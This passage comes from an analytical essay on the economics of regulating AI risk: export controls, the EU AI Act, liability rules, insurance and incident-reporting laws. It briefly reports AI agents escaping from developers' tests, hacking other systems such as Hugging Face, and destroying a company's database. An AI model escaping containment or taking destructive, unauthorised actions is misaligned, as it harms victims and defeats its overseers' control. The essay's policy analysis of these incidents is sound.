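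Officials also had a quarrel with Anthropic itself. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that one official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the flaw. Another said the controls were a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The administration may therefore have had less to lose by acting against Anthropic than against a company it got on with, but one case isn't enough to separate that motive from fear of an attack.

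The restrictions didn't last long. On 26 June the Commerce Department let "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. In return it had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic argued that other available models could already do what the researcher had got Fable 5 to do, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed. In the opinion piece *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, Cody (2026) concludes that this made the restriction hard to sustain. Lost revenue and angry customers probably mattered too, as Olson's theory would suggest.

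### A voluntary framework that nobody outside can read

The June action may have changed other developers' behaviour. On the day of the partial exemption, another developer announced that it would release its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. If cooperating costs a developer $5 million and a sudden shutdown would cost it $500 million, a 1% chance of a shutdown is enough to justify cooperating.

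Firms can respond properly to a regulator's threat only if they know what triggers it. In October the Trump administration's AI testing framework was still unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, notes that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether developers could still share models with other governments. In November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

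Some secrecy is useful, as it was with Lojack. If developers knew the exact test questions, they could train their models to pass. But keeping the rules themselves secret makes it harder for developers to know what to do, and for anyone else to tell whether officials applied the rules fairly or missed something.

That suits officials who want to avoid blame. It could also suit developers that have seen the framework, since newcomers would have to guess what it requires. Stigler would have expected such an advantage, though it may be accidental.

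### Europe, Australia and the Paris Call

The European Union's AI Act is a clearer exception to the idea that governments wait for a scandal before they regulate, since it passed in 2024, long before the break-ins of 2026. Its rules for general-purpose models impose costs on a few developers for the benefit of a large public. The EU may have been able to pass them partly because most leading developers are American, so fewer employees and voters in Europe would take their side.

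Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The inspection game implies that the Commission's willingness to investigate matters more than whether the cap is 3% or 6% of turnover.

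Enforcement has followed visible incidents more closely than lawmaking did. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. If the Commission mainly investigates companies that disclose such incidents, others will have more reason not to disclose theirs. The Commission can avoid this by also auditing companies that have reported nothing.

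Australia's response to the Medicare break-in fits Wilson's account better. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The harm was small, but the incident involved a famous foreign company and a health service that every Australian knows. Officials may also have been glad to direct attention to OpenAI, since the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

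On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Politicians could take credit for it while requiring almost nothing of any developer, which may be why it was easy to agree. The warnings could still be useful, because a company that learns about an attack early can protect itself even if nobody punishes the developer responsible.

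### Why one lenient country can be enough

Regulation across countries can be a weakest-link problem, because an attacker needs only one capable model, and where it was trained matters little. Suppose four countries have developers whose models could help criminals. Three of the countries each lose 10 from misuse, and the fourth loses only 2. Each country that adopts strict rules loses 3, and the rules stop the misuse only if all four adopt them.

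The fourth country won't pay 3 to save 2, so the other three lose 10 each. They could pay it slightly more than 1 to adopt the rules. But governments may not want to pay a rival, and they would need a way to check that it had adopted them.

A country's regulations also burden other countries. The June order targeted foreign nationals, who cannot vote in American elections. *License To Model* warns that companies outside the United States could lose access to AI tools they depend on. American officials had little reason to consider that loss.

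Strict rules on the leading models can still help if the best unrestricted model is nine months behind, because defenders have those nine months to fix the flaws that the leading models can find. If Anthropic was right that other models could already do the tasks that worried officials, the lag in June was probably close to zero, at least for those tasks.

Some dangers don't depend on the rules of the most lenient country. Better containment of OpenAI's July test would have protected Hugging Face regardless of other countries' rules.

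Regulators of a large market can also set conditions for foreign developers. The EU's powers cover models sold there even if a company trained them elsewhere, and a developer may find it cheaper to meet the strictest standard everywhere than to maintain two versions. The developer could instead sell its best model only outside the EU. The EU also has little power over a criminal who downloads an open model from another country and runs it at home.

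## Liability and insurance as ways to make the right party pay

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. A court can impose it after the harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to decide in advance which precautions a firm needs. Victims bring claims themselves, so enforcement doesn't depend on officials who gain little from preventing scattered losses. Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which usually knows its own systems best.

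### How liability changes what a firm spends

Liability raises *s*, the firm's share of the loss, towards 1. The deployer that bore only 3 of the 10 in damage from a successful attack did not buy a defence costing 3. If courts make it pay third parties for the other 7, the defence becomes worth buying.

In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) compares the two main liability rules. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less care than a court requires. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

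Suppose a failure causes $100 million of harm and the court sets the standard of care at $3 million. The numbers in this and later worked examples are invented unless a source is named. The costs below are in millions of dollars.

| Firm spends on care | Chance of a failure | Cost to everyone | Cost to the firm, strict liability | Cost to the firm, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
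| 3 | 8% | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| 6 | 6% | 12 | 12 | 6 |

Both rules lead the firm to spend 3, which is also best for society as a whole. But under negligence a careful firm pays nothing for the failures that still happen, which cost victims 8 on average, so a risky product costs the firm less than it costs society. If the product brings in 7 before these costs, a firm under negligence earns 4 by selling it, while society as a whole loses 4. Under strict liability the firm would also pay the 8, lose 4, and drop the product.

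Strict liability is also easier for a court to apply, because the court only has to measure the harm. To apply the negligence rule well, it has to work out how much care was worth taking and how much the firm took. Few judges could say how closely a developer should watch 1,200 agents in a test. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives research as an example of what is hard to include in the standard, so a developer could meet the standard and still do too little research into safer methods. Firms that can't predict the standard may also take too much care, to guard against a mistaken ruling.

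Victims can often take care too, as PocketOS could have done by keeping a separate backup. Under plain strict liability they have no financial reason to do so, because they get full compensation. Courts can fix this by refusing compensation to careless victims, a defence called *contributory negligence*. Suppose the victim in the example can spend 1 on its own protection, which cuts the chance of a failure from 8% to 5% when the firm is careful. Under this defence, a victim that skips the protection bears an expected loss of 8, so it spends the 1, and the total expected cost falls from 11 to 9. The ordinary negligence rule gives the same result, because the victims of a careful firm bear their own losses.

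None of these rules corrects every incentive, because whichever side does not bear the remaining loss will do too much of the risky activity, whether that is releasing new agents or connecting old systems to the internet.

### When the injurer can't be found, can't pay or isn't sued

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that decide whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers know far more about their AI models than officials do, which favours liability. Running costs could favour either system. Liability costs little until something goes wrong, but Shavell cites several estimates that legal and other costs then come to at least as much as victims receive. Diffuse threats favour regulation, because victims often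 don't sue or can't find an injurer who can pay.

Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of harm, but investigators trace such harm to its source only one time in five. If the court awards $10 million, the firm responsible expects to pay $2 million on average. To make it expect the full $10 million, the court must award five times as much, or $50 million. The general formula is

- damages = *h*/*q*

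where *h* is the harm and *q* is the probability that the injurer has to pay for it.

A firm with only $30 million can't pay $50 million in damages. It expects to lose a fifth of $30 million, or $6 million, so it won't spend $8 million on a safeguard that would prevent the harm. Such a firm is *judgment-proof*, meaning it can't pay the damages a court could award and so isn't fully deterred by them. The last column shows how the same firm fares at other rates of tracing.

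| Harm traced to its source | Damages needed | What a firm with $30 million expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $10 million | $10 million |
| One time in 2 | $20 million | $10 million |
| One time in 5 | $50 million | $6 million |
| One time in 20 | $200 million | $1.5 million |

Higher damages still help when the chance of being traced is one in five, since they triple the firm's expected payment to $6 million. But they also give firms more reason to hide. A rich firm facing fivefold damages saves $5 million on average by halving the chance that anyone traces the harm. Shavell would reserve higher damages for injurers who are likely to escape, such as a firm that dumps toxic waste at night. On that principle, a developer that identifies itself, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face, should pay less than one that keeps quiet and gets caught.

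Many victims never sue. In one of Shavell's examples, a harm of 100 is certain unless the injurer spends 1 on care, which cuts the probability of harm to 1%. Suing costs the victim 200, so nobody sues and the injurer takes no care. If victims could commit to suing anyway, the expected total cost of care, harm and lawsuits would fall from 100 to 4. If an AI-written scam took $40 from each of 100,000 people, they would have the same problem. A class action, in which one case covers everybody, would combine their losses into a $4 million claim, provided someone could find the scammer.

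A government can fill some of these gaps with regulation or taxes. Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about risks and injurers too often escape paying. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, proposes using liability as fully as possible and adding a tax only for harm that won't lead to a suit. A firm that expects to pay $2 million in damages for $10 million of harm would owe a tax of $8 million. To set the tax, the government would have to estimate the expected harm, which liability doesn't require.

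### When several parties contributed

Suppose an intruder has to get past two firms' systems to cause damage of 100 to a third party. The chance of a break-in is 30% if both firms are careless, 20% if one is careful and 10% if both are. Each firm's care costs it 6 and reduces the expected damage by 10.

If strict liability splits the damages equally between two firms, care costs each firm 6 but saves it only 5, so neither takes care. Under negligence, a firm that is careless while the other is careful pays the whole 100 if harm occurs, or 20 on average. Each firm would therefore rather spend the 6 on care. Shavell finds that negligence generally works better than strict liability when injurers act separately, which is a reason to favour it for threats with many causes.

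Courts also need to know who caused the harm. Traditionally, a defendant pays for all of the harm if the probability that it was the cause exceeds 50%, and for nothing otherwise. If any of three developers' models could equally well have written a scam, the probability for each is only one in three, so none of them pays. Under *market-share liability*, which courts have sometimes used, each pays in proportion to its market share, which is a third if they are the same size. Together they then pay for the full harm, but a developer that blocks almost all scams may pay as much as a rival of the same size that blocks none.

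### Should developers pay for crimes committed with their models?

A criminal who attacks companies in another country is hard to trace and may have little money. One standard response is to hold a second party liable if it has some control over the wrongdoer, as courts hold employers liable for their staff. For crimes that use AI, the obvious second party is the developer.

Executives at the Reuters NEXT conference in New York in December 2026 disagreed about how much responsibility AI developers should bear for attacks. Steve Cahillane, chief executive of the food company Kraft Heinz, wanted "a much heavier dose of responsibility" for model creators, though he wasn't sure who should pay for attacks. He now holds a cybersecurity meeting every week instead of every month, so the threat takes up company time even if nobody breaks in. Amin Vahdat, Google's infrastructure chief, compared the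 question to whether computer manufacturers should be liable when people use their machines to do harm. Carol Tomé, who runs the delivery company UPS, took a position in between. She said she would feel very responsible if data held by UPS were lost, but wanted accountability to match responsibility, depending on the situation.

The argument for making developers pay is that they profit from the models and choose the safeguards. One developer can block a type of attack once, while thousands of possible victims would each have to defend themselves. The argument against is that models are general tools, and developers often can't tell an attacker from a defender making the same request. A developer that had to pay for every crime committed with its models might stop them from helping with any security work, including investigations of break-ins.

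Vahdat's comparison is weakest for models that developers run on their own servers. A developer can watch how customers use such a model and cut them off, which a computer manufacturer can't do. The comparison works better for open models, because their developers lose control of them, though the developers chose to release them.

The right amount of liability also depends on how much the developer's model added to the expected harm. Suppose an attacker who uses it has a 12% chance of doing $10 million of damage, and would have had a 10% chance with a free model. The expected damage is $1.2 million, but the developer's model added only $0.2 million of that. Under strict liability for all the damage, the developer would expect to pay six times the harm its model added. Shavell shows that strict liability for harm a firm didn't cause can discourage useful activity.

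A negligence rule therefore suits crimes by customers better. The developer would pay only if it had left out safeguards that were worth their cost, and potential victims like UPS would still have a reason to protect their data. The case for strict liability is much stronger for break-ins by a developer's own agents, since the developer decides what to test and how to contain it.

### What the law says in December 2026

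American law leaves much of this open. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets victims sue an intruder but bars claims under it for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. If a criminal uses AI to break into a company, the company can't sue the model's developer under the Act for careless design, though it can still try an ordinary negligence claim under state law. The Act also covers only intentional access, and it is unclear how that applies when an AI agent breaks in and its developer never wanted it to.

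Section 230, a 1996 law, shields web companies from liability for what their users post. AI companies may get less protection because they help to create the content, according to a Moody's Analytics report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2025 took opposite approaches to AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, proposed treating AI systems as products, so that people harmed by them could sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, proposed protecting developers from many claims about errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, as long as the developers publish certain information about those products. The RISE Act would leave more of the loss with professionals, who can check a model's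 answers but can't fix the model.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further than current American law. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Weak cybersecurity can count as a defect, and a manufacturer owes the victim no less when a hacker contributed to the harm. If a product is so complex that a victim would struggle to prove a defect, a court can presume the defect once the victim shows that it is likely. When several companies are liable, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them.

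These provisions deal with several of the problems that stop victims from recovering their losses. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. The Directive therefore doesn't compensate a company that loses business to a hacker or a person who loses only savings to a scam.

### How an insurer can act as a regulator

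A firm that might have to pay damages can insure against them. Insurance could make the firm careless, a problem called moral hazard, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) studies when it makes firms more careful instead. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup, but the company did not fund the research.

Suppose a firm with $30 million has a 2% chance each year of doing $500 million of harm, and a $3 million safeguard would halve that chance. Without insurance, the firm can lose only its $30 million, so the safeguard saves it 1% of that, or $0.3 million, and the firm doesn't buy it. If the law makes the firm insure itself fully, and the insurer charges the expected loss, the safeguard cuts the yearly premium from $10 million to $5 million and the firm buys it. The law has to require the insurance because the firm wouldn't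 choose to pay $10 million to cover a loss that costs it $0.6 million on average.

All this depends on whether the insurer can see that the firm has the safeguard. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the firm has even less reason to buy the safeguard than it would without insurance.

Insurers can also refuse to cover firms that lack certain protections. Cyber insurers, for example, often require firms to ask staff for a second proof of identity when they log in. American car insurers paid for research into safer cars and published crash ratings. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers to inspect the nuclear plants it covers, and charges plants more if the inspections go badly.

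The studies that Trout reviews suggest that insurance reduces pollution disasters, such as leaks from storage tanks, but can make small, frequent pollution worse. Some insurers have helped their customers avoid lawsuits rather than prevent harm, for instance by hiring lawyers who keep damaging findings secret. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which leaves less to argue about in court. Negligence also lets an insurer that covers a whole industry reduce its payouts by keeping standards of care low, because courts often judge a firm's care by what others in its industry do.

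Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, and only against specific catastrophes. Each policy would cover a minimum of about $2 billion and couldn't exclude failures of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer couldn't use a *captive*, an insurer that it owns and that covers only it. Ideally the developers would form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, since mutuals have the best record of preventing losses. If they didn't, the government would make insurance companies form a joint pool.

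He expects much less from a rule requiring many developers and deployers to carry policies of around $100 million. Insurers would compete for the business, study each customer only briefly and learn how large the risks were only after claims came in.

It is less clear how much the better version would change a large developer's behaviour. In 2025 Trout judged that a sudden bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, would bankrupt many AI startups but not Alphabet or Microsoft. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Once Anthropic had listed its shares, $20 billion was less than 2% of its market value, though that value could fall quickly after a disaster. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the amount covered for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. A company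 of that size could easily afford this, so the insurer's inspections would probably affect its behaviour more than the price of the policy.

A mutual would also let rival developers set one another's safety conditions. They all want to avoid a disaster that would turn the public against AI, but they would gain from conditions that newcomers can't meet, as Stigler would have expected.

Two legal scholars, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, doubt that insurers could tell a safer developer from a riskier one. Trout agrees that this is hard but says insurers could at least base premiums on the scale of a developer's operations and where customers use its models, which would discourage reckless expansion. He also concedes that insurance always struggles with diffuse harm. An insurer pays only what its customer would owe, so if victims of scams never sue, the insurer has no reason to care whether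 a model helps scammers.

### Why losses that strike together are hard to insure

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent of one another, the total typically differs from that average by about $10 million (one standard deviation), so premiums of $130 million would cover almost any year.

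Now suppose that all 10,000 customers rely on one AI model and the only danger is a flaw in that model that would hit them all. The insurer still pays $100 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. To be sure it can pay, it needs about $10 billion in reserve. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the reserve costs $500 million a year, or $50,000 for each policy. Because the expected claim on a policy is only $10,000, many customers would rather go without insurance.

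Even a weak correlation between customers' losses makes an insurer's total claims much harder to predict. If the correlation between any two customers' claims is 0.01, on a scale where 1 means they always have losses together, the standard deviation of total claims rises from $10 million to $100 million. Selling more policies hardly helps, because the new customers share the same risk.

Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI and the law*, see this danger in an attack that the security firm Sysdig reported in July 2026. By Sysdig's account, an AI agent took more than 600 actions without human direction and destroyed a company's database. It got in through a flaw that already had a fix and login details that nobody had changed. Many other companies have the same weaknesses, so attackers could cheaply repeat the attack on thousands of them at once. The agent also threw away the key needed to unlock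 the data, so paying a ransom, a usual response under cyber policies, would not have recovered it.

Insurers have survived software failures that hit many policyholders at once. According to Trout, the NotPetya attack of 2017 cost them about $3 billion and the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and neither disrupted the cyber insurance market. Low coverage limits and many exclusions helped. Insurers did much worse with dangers they hadn't considered. The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, mostly under policies that had included terrorism at no extra charge.

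Franzoni (2015), in *Liability law and uncertainty spreading*, finds that negligence is preferable to strict liability when harms are correlated and victims are numerous. In the example, strict liability would put the entire $10 billion loss on one developer, which might go bankrupt. Under negligence, if the developer had been careful, each victim would bear a $1 million loss. This is a good argument if the main aim is to spread losses that nobody could have prevented. It is weaker if the developer could have prevented them but this would be hard to prove in court.

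### What insurers covered in 2026

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, Hindustan Times reports. Some insurers may therefore have promised to pay for AI losses without charging for them, as insurers once did with terrorism.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks. In January 2026, the standard American forms for general liability insurance, which covers ordinary claims by outsiders, gained optional exclusions for generative AI. One excludes injury, property damage and advertising harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that the National Law Review warns could apply even when AI was only one of several causes. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion that may apply to almost any use of AI, including software a business doesn't realise contains it.

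It is unclear how many insurers apply the exclusions. Artzt and deVadoss write that most large ones have adopted the standard wording or something broader. Hindustan Times says AIG and Chubb, two of the largest, have the option to use the standard wording in future. The broker Marsh told insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and that it would advise clients to buy elsewhere if they did.

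Insurance usually protects companies that suffer an AI attack better than those whose AI causes one. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access by a person or a program, and few insurers had changed that by late 2026, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). For the company that ran the AI agent, a professional liability policy will generally pay only if someone alleges that the company itself did something wrong, and showing that the agent "went rogue" may not be enough.

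Stewarts also points out that payouts can depend on whether thousands of actions by agents count as one event or many. Suppose an agent breaks into 50 of a customer's systems and does $80,000 of damage to each. The policy covers up to $5 million per event, but the customer pays the first $100,000 of each. The insurer pays $3.9 million if the break-ins count as one event, but nothing if they count as 50, because each loss is then below $100,000.

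Insurance policies written specifically for AI had low limits in 2026. Munich Re, which mostly insures other insurers, covered errors by AI models up to $50 million. Insurers that specialise in AI, and would gain from selling more cover, put the largest developers' possible liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs one of these insurers, told the *Wall Street Journal* that developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Some people in the industry want the US government to pay losses above what private insurance covers.

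Even a small policy can help a buyer who can't judge a model's security. Insurers often test a model before they cover it, and unlike TRUSTe, they lose money if they approve a bad one. Buyers may still learn little from a policy about the largest risks, which it probably excludes.

Insurance can also discourage people from reporting problems. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that if staff report a safety problem internally under the industry's voluntary accord, an insurer could sometimes use the report to refuse to cover executives' personal liability. This would give executives a strong reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to prefer that staff not put them in writing.

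### The nuclear precedent

The best-known model for a backstop comes from nuclear power. In the 1950s insurers wouldn't cover unlimited losses from a nuclear accident, and electricity companies wouldn't build plants without affordable cover. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 required plants in the United States to carry insurance, committed the government to cover losses beyond what private insurers would pay, and limited total liability for an accident, at first to $560 million. Insurers pooled their money in what became American Nuclear Insurers.

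The pool has been profitable, and its prices contained useful information. A 1981 study that Trout cites worked out from the premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running a reactor. A report for the government had estimated once in 20,000 years. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. (Premiums normally include a margin for costs and profit, so the comparison may flatter the insurers slightly.)

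The limit on liability is the main argument against copying the Act. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of doing $200 billion of harm, and a safeguard costing $50 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would save society an expected $100 million a year. If the law limits liability to $20 billion, it would save the developer only $10 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. The limit makes no difference to a startup with $1 billion, which couldn't pay $20 billion anyway. The limit weakens incentives only for the developers that could pay for most of a disaster.

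Trout thinks a high enough limit would do little damage, because firms stop taking more care once the possible loss is very large. That may be true of managers who regard any bankruptcy as equally bad, but it is less likely to be true of a company worth $1.3 trillion, which could survive a loss of $20 billion but perhaps not one of $200 billion.

The Act also didn't get plant operators to police one another. A 1975 amendment made them share the cost of any large accident, but they had to pay only after it happened. They set up an effective safety body only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Trout argues from this that developers should pay premiums from the start. Insurers have also remained willing to cover only a limited amount of the risk, since the pool's maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, is not much higher than in 1957.

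A reactor is also easier to insure than an AI model. It stays in one place and changes slowly, and a large radioactive leak has an obvious source. A developer can replace a model overnight, anyone can copy an open one, and victims may never learn which model an attacker used. The nuclear precedent therefore fits a disaster caused by a leading developer's own AI agents much better than crimes that outsiders commit using a model.

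Trout suggests that governments could charge developers for a backstop covering disasters too large for private insurers. Riskier developers would pay higher premiums, so the charge would work like a tax on risk. Officials would have to guess the premiums, and developers would lobby to keep them low, but a free backstop's premium of zero is certainly too low.

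## Subsidies, disclosure and shared defence

Damages and insurance premiums work only if somebody can tell how much harm each firm caused, and often nobody can. If thousands of companies rely on one neglected software library, a court can't sensibly divide the loss from a break-in among all those that could have paid to fix it. Governments can instead subsidise protection, require firms to report attacks, or help pay for defences that everyone uses.

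### Paying firms to protect one another

In the earlier total-effort example, each of 100 firms gets only a hundredth of the benefit of its own effort, so together they stop at 2.3 units, at a cost of 1 per unit, when 6.9 would be best. If the government pays 99% of the cost, each firm pays a hundredth of the cost for a hundredth of the benefit, and total effort rises to 6.9. The subsidy costs taxpayers 6.8, but the total cost to everyone falls from 102 to 8. These numbers, like those in the later worked examples, are invented. Taxing each firm an amount equal to the expected loss its insecurity causes the others would have the same effect.

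The government doesn't need to get the rate exactly right. If it pays only 90%, effort rises to 4.6 and the total cost is still about 15. Knowing how a firm spends the money is harder, because it can, for instance, relabel ordinary computer spending as security.

### Why a voluntary scheme can run short of money

Firms could also run such a scheme themselves, by collecting money from those that benefit and paying whoever does the work. In *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) proved that no scheme of payments and rewards can guarantee all three of these conditions in every security game: the firms reach the social optimum, each of them prefers joining to staying out, and the scheme doesn't lose money.

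In one of their two counterexamples, a central firm's security protects all the others. Suppose a company maintains software that nine other firms use. A breach costs each of the ten firms 100, and its probability is e^(−*x*) if the maintainer spends *x* on security. If the maintainer considers only its own costs, it spends 4.6, the probability of a breach is 1%, and every firm expects to lose 1. The ten firms' combined costs would be lowest if it spent 6.9, which would cut each firm's expected loss to 0.1.

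The maintainer would have to spend 2.3 more to save itself 0.9, so it needs a payment of 1.4. The nine users would save 0.9 each, or 8.1 in total, so their savings seem more than enough to cover the payment.

But if one user refuses to join, the other nine firms still want good protection and do best if the maintainer spends 6.8. The user that stayed out then expects to lose 0.11 instead of 0.10, so joining is worth only about 0.01 to it. The same is true for every user, so the scheme can collect at most 0.1 from all nine users, 1.3 less than it needs.

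With *N* firms, including the maintainer, the most that can be left over after paying the maintainer is

- 1 − ln *N*

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is positive for two firms and negative for three or more.

A firm that refuses to join is relying on the others to continue without it. If the firms could commit to abandoning the scheme unless everybody joined, each would pay up to 0.9. Ten firms might manage to sign such a contract. Among thousands, at least one would refuse for an unrelated reason, and the rest would probably not give up their own protection to punish it.

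The other counterexample approximates a weakest-link game. The scheme again loses money if enough firms take part, but how many depends on how closely the game resembles a strict weakest link. By Naghizadeh and Liu's formula, the scheme loses money with three firms under a loose approximation, but can include up to 43 without a loss under a closer one. A firm that leaves the scheme and does less about security weakens its own protection as well as everyone else's, so it has less to gain by leaving.

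All three conditions can hold in some games, for instance when a firm that left the scheme would have to start paying for protection itself. But in one group of games that Naghizadeh and Liu simulated, the schemes that would have done the most good also needed the most outside money.

A government can provide that money, or it can make everyone pay. In the example, 1.3 from taxpayers would lower the ten firms' total cost by 6.7. The firms could also offer members what Olson called a selective incentive, a benefit that outsiders don't get, such as early warnings of attacks.

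### Why firms keep attacks to themselves

A public report of a break-in helps buyers compare products and gives insurers data for setting premiums. Other defenders can also learn from it what to look for, which matters more when an attacker can easily repeat the same attack on a thousand companies. Most of these benefits go to people other than the reporting firm.

A firm may lose by reporting. Moore and Anderson point out that many businesses stay silent to protect their reputations and share prices, and that banks in most countries won't publish even their total losses from online fraud. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) studied laws that require firms to disclose breaches. In a working version of the paper, they cite a finding that share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a firm disclosed a privacy breach. The fall was short-lived,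 but for a company worth $10 billion it would amount to $60 million, which a manager may not want to explain.

Security companies also keep useful information from one another. Banks hire specialists to find and remove phishing websites, and these specialists treat their lists of sites as a competitive advantage. In a study that Moore and Anderson describe, a specialist didn't know about up to 40% of the phishing sites it was supposed to remove, although others did. The researchers estimated that 120 banks were risking at least $330 million a year because their two contractors didn't share lists. That is almost $3 million per bank, probably far more than sharing would have cost.

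AI developers have a similar reason not to share details of the attackers they ban. Those details would help a rival make its product safer without paying for them.

### What breach-notification laws achieved

The best evidence on compulsory disclosure comes from American laws that require organisations to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. California's was the first, and all fifty states had one by 2018. Romanosky and colleagues used the states' different adoption dates to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average between 2002 and 2009. An analysis described in iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* found no statistically significant effect on identity theft as a whole, possibly because lost wallets and other causes account for more of it than breaches do.

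The laws also differ from one another. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, estimated the effects of separate provisions by comparing each state that adopted one with a weighted mix of states that hadn't. These are the approximate changes in reports of identity theft:

| Provision | Change in reports |
|---|---|
| Firms must also notify a state regulator | −10% |
| The law covers encrypted data too | −10% |
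| Basic notice to the people affected, or a right to sue | −3% to −5% |
| Firms must disclose even breaches they consider low-risk | +5% |

The result for encrypted data fits a study that Moore and Anderson describe. Hospitals that encrypted their disks had more breaches, apparently because staff became careless. An exemption for encrypted data may therefore relieve some firms of pressure they need.

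The increase in the last row is harder to interpret because the data count reported thefts, not all thefts. People who receive a notice may check their accounts and report a theft they would otherwise have missed. They may also get so many notices that they ignore the important ones. The 10% figure for notifying regulators is also uncertain, since states that require this may be stricter about privacy in other ways.

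Supporters of disclosure laws expect firms to improve their security because they fear losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked for such a loss at Home Depot, an American chain of home-improvement stores from which criminals stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. They compared 188 stores that had a competing Lowe's within three miles with 114 that didn't, reasoning that angry customers could switch more easily if a Lowe's was nearby. They found no sign over 20 weeks that customers left.

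This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The estimated effect on sales is zero, but it is so imprecise that a 15% fall would be consistent with the data. The estimate for visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The data cover only debit-card purchases through one bank. Still, American law limits what customers lose to card fraud, so they had little reason to shop elsewhere. A company that sends confidential documents to an AI developer has more at stake and might well leave after a breach.

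Kesari concludes that the laws work mainly by helping people limit the damage, and that trying to shame firms may be counterproductive. If that is right, an incident report does the most good when it reaches somebody who can act on it quickly.

### Incident reports from AI developers

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act already requires reporting, and the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds deadlines.

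| | California | New York (from 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
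| Report goes to | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The two states use the same definition of a *critical safety incident*. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury
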